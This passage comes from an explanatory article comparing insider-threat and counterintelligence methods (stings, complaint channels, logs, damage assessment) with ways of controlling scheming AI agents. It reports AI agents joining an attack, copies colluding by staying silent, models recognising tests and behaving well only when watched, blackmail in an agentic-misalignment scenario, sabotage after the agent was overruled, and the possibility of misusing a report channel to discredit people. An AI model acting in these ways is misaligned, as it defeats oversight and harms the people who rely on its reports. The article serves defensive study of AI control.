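A company could also ask agents to report one another. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that copies of a model don't always protect each other. Staff could easily check a tip by reading the log of what the accused agent had done. But the absence of tips would be weak evidence of safety, because agents with a shared goal might all keep quiet. If agents reported every small oddity, staff would have as many false alarms as before.

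### Sting operations

In a sting operation, investigators stage an opportunity to misbehave and see whether the subject takes it. Kelly explains that stings on people are expensive and legally delicate. The FBI needs good grounds for suspicion before it starts one, and it has to avoid entrapment, which means inducing people to commit crimes they weren't otherwise disposed to commit. Offering to buy secrets from a randomly chosen employee as a test would be highly unusual. Employers do routinely send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords, but Kelly has never heard of anyone losing a job for falling for one.

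Stings also have an uncertain record. They have caught some spies, but Redwood Research points out that it's hard to compare that number with the number who escaped. A careful spy who chooses his own buyer and hides his identity, as Hanssen did, may not respond to a stranger's offer.

Most of these obstacles disappear with models. Kelly notes that an AI model doesn't have constitutional rights. Shlegeris adds that a company can spread the effort of running stings over all the work the model does. He compares the model to an employee who lives for a million years. An employer could justify spending 1,000 years of staff time on stings for that employee, or 0.1% of the employee's working life. The same share of a 40-year human career is about two weeks, which is hardly enough time to invent a convincing foreign spy. A company can also erase the model's memory after each sting and try again with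 a different story.

The main objection is that the model may recognise the test. Suppose a model would take 5% of real opportunities to misbehave, but it recognises four out of five stings and behaves well in those. Each sting then has a 1% chance of catching it, and the chance that at least one of 300 independent stings succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If a model recognises only some stings, catching it therefore takes more of them but is still possible. If it recognises every sting, no number of them will catch it. Three hundred versions of the same story may share a detail that gives them all away, and they would then be little more useful than a single version.

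Stings that find no misconduct are harder to interpret than stings that catch some. By the rule used earlier, 300 stings without misconduct mean that the model misbehaves in at most about 1% of stings. If it recognised four out of five as stings, only the other 60 would show how it treats real opportunities, and the limit for those would be about 5%. The company doesn't know how many the model recognised, and the internal readings that Graves describes suggest that asking the model would give too low a number.

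Entrapment remains a problem with models, though for a different reason than with humans. If testers push a model hard enough, they may learn only that it gives in to extreme pressure, and little about how it behaves in ordinary work. A good sting should therefore offer an opportunity that could plausibly arise on the job and leave the model an easy honest choice.

Frequent stings might also change how models treat real situations. A scheming model that can't tell stings from real situations may behave well in both, which is what the company wants. But a model that thinks its actions in tests don't matter may do real damage if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one, as Claude may have done in the incidents Anthropic investigated.

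Stings may be especially good at preventing a human spy and a scheming model from working together. Redwood Research suggests that a company could have an employee pretend to want the model's help in stealing it, and could also have the model offer to help employees steal it. A real spy and a real schemer would then each have reason to fear that the other was a test. Two human spies can get around this by meeting outside work, which a spy and a model can't easily do.

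### Giving an agent a way to object

Some insider programs try to prevent betrayal by giving unhappy employees a legitimate way to complain. The organization Wiser Human tested this idea on ten models by adding measures from insider programs to Anthropic's blackmail scenario, including a channel for raising concerns and a bulletin reminding the agent of company rules. The best measures reduced the blackmail rate across the models from 38.7% to 0.85% without any retraining.

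The result is impressive, but it is easier to explain because Anthropic had deliberately closed off honest routes in the original scenario, and the new channel reopened that kind of route. The experiment suggests that many models resort to blackmail because they lack a better option, which fits the view that misconduct depends heavily on the situation.

Testing ten models shows that the effect isn't peculiar to one developer, but all ten faced variations of the same story. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes its exact scenarios as unlikely to occur in the real world. Lynch and colleagues later found four other kinds of misconduct, and in their sabotage scenario the agent had already objected twice and been overruled. A complaints channel may work less well once the agent knows the answer is no. Recent Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in the original test, so that test can't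 show whether the channel would improve their behaviour.

A channel like this reduces the number of attempts without making the monitor better at catching them. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of blackmail attempts. Of the 3,870 attempts without the channel, about 194 would go unnoticed. If the 85 that remain with the channel come from more determined agents, and the monitor misses half, about 43 would go unnoticed. The company would be much safer with the channel, even though the monitor's miss rate would be ten times as high.

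The channel is least likely to help with a scheming model that wants something the company would never grant. Such a model might even misuse the channel. Wiser Human worries that future models could report people selectively to discredit anyone who might later restrict them.

Threats of punishment are harder to adapt to models. Organizations try to deter human insiders by convincing them that they will probably be caught. Martin and Mercer apply this idea to outsiders who might tamper with a model, because they are people and can fear the consequences. A model has no career or freedom to lose, though it may also behave better if it expects to be caught.

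### After a confirmed catch

When an agency catches a spy, it has to work out what the spy gave away, which is much easier with good records. In 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources in the KGB. A task force tried to find out who could have betrayed them, but the FBI had controlled its documents so poorly that nobody could list the employees who had known about the two men. The task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although Hanssen had betrayed both sources.

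A company with complete logs could quickly list everything an agent had read or changed. Barrett and colleagues propose suspending a scheming agent and withdrawing all the code it has contributed since the last version people had verified. But if 100 copies each made 20 changes a day for 90 days, there would be 180,000 changes to check. At 15 minutes per change, this would take 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work for one person. The company couldn't safely give the job to the same model, and some of the code might already be in products customers were using.

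Changes to code can at least be reversed. Graves is more concerned about an agent that has influenced intelligence reports, because fixing the model wouldn't undo decisions officials have already made. The agency would have to find out which reports the agent had shaped, who had relied on them and which conclusions to reconsider.

A company that catches a model can study it afterwards, which is an advantage over catching a spy. When the FBI began to suspect Hanssen, it offered him a job at headquarters so that it could watch him more closely. A company could instead suspend all the working copies of a model and keep one in isolation for experiments, for instance to find out what else triggers the same behaviour.

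Suspending every copy may be very disruptive, though. A reader of Shlegeris's post noted that a company with 100 software developers can dismiss one who behaves badly and lose 1% of the team, but if one of 100 agents running on the same model behaves badly, any remedy has to apply to all 100. Shlegeris made the same point to Kelly, saying that it's hard to "simultaneously fire everybody". A company that can't work without its agents will be under pressure to treat the first case it catches as a one-off error. It can reduce that pressure by keeping a model from another AI developer ready, or enough staff to continue the essential work.

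The table sets out how far each method transfers:

| Method | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Yes | They record conduct whatever the motive, and agents leave fuller records than people |
| Restricted access | Yes | Computers can enforce the same limits on agents |
| A central office for warnings | Yes | The weakness is in the organization |
| Vetting | With changes | Tests of conduct and a close reading of the assignment replace personal history |
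| Interviews | With changes | A company can repeat them endlessly and compare the answers with internal readings |
| Anomaly detection | With changes | Comparing copies with each other can hide a shared fault |
| Separation of duties | With changes | Reviewers should be people or unrelated models |
| Sting operations | With changes | They are cheaper and repeatable, but the model may recognise them |
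| Channels for complaints | With changes | They worked well in one scenario, but a scheming model may ignore or misuse them |
| Damage assessment | With changes | It has to cover the work of every copy |
| Debts, associates and lifestyle | No | Models have no direct equivalent |
| Polygraphs | No | Models have no bodily responses to measure |
| Informants in a foreign service | Mostly no | They help only if an outsider has tampered with the model |
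| Threats of dismissal or prison | Mostly no | A model may avoid detection, but it has no career or freedom to lose |
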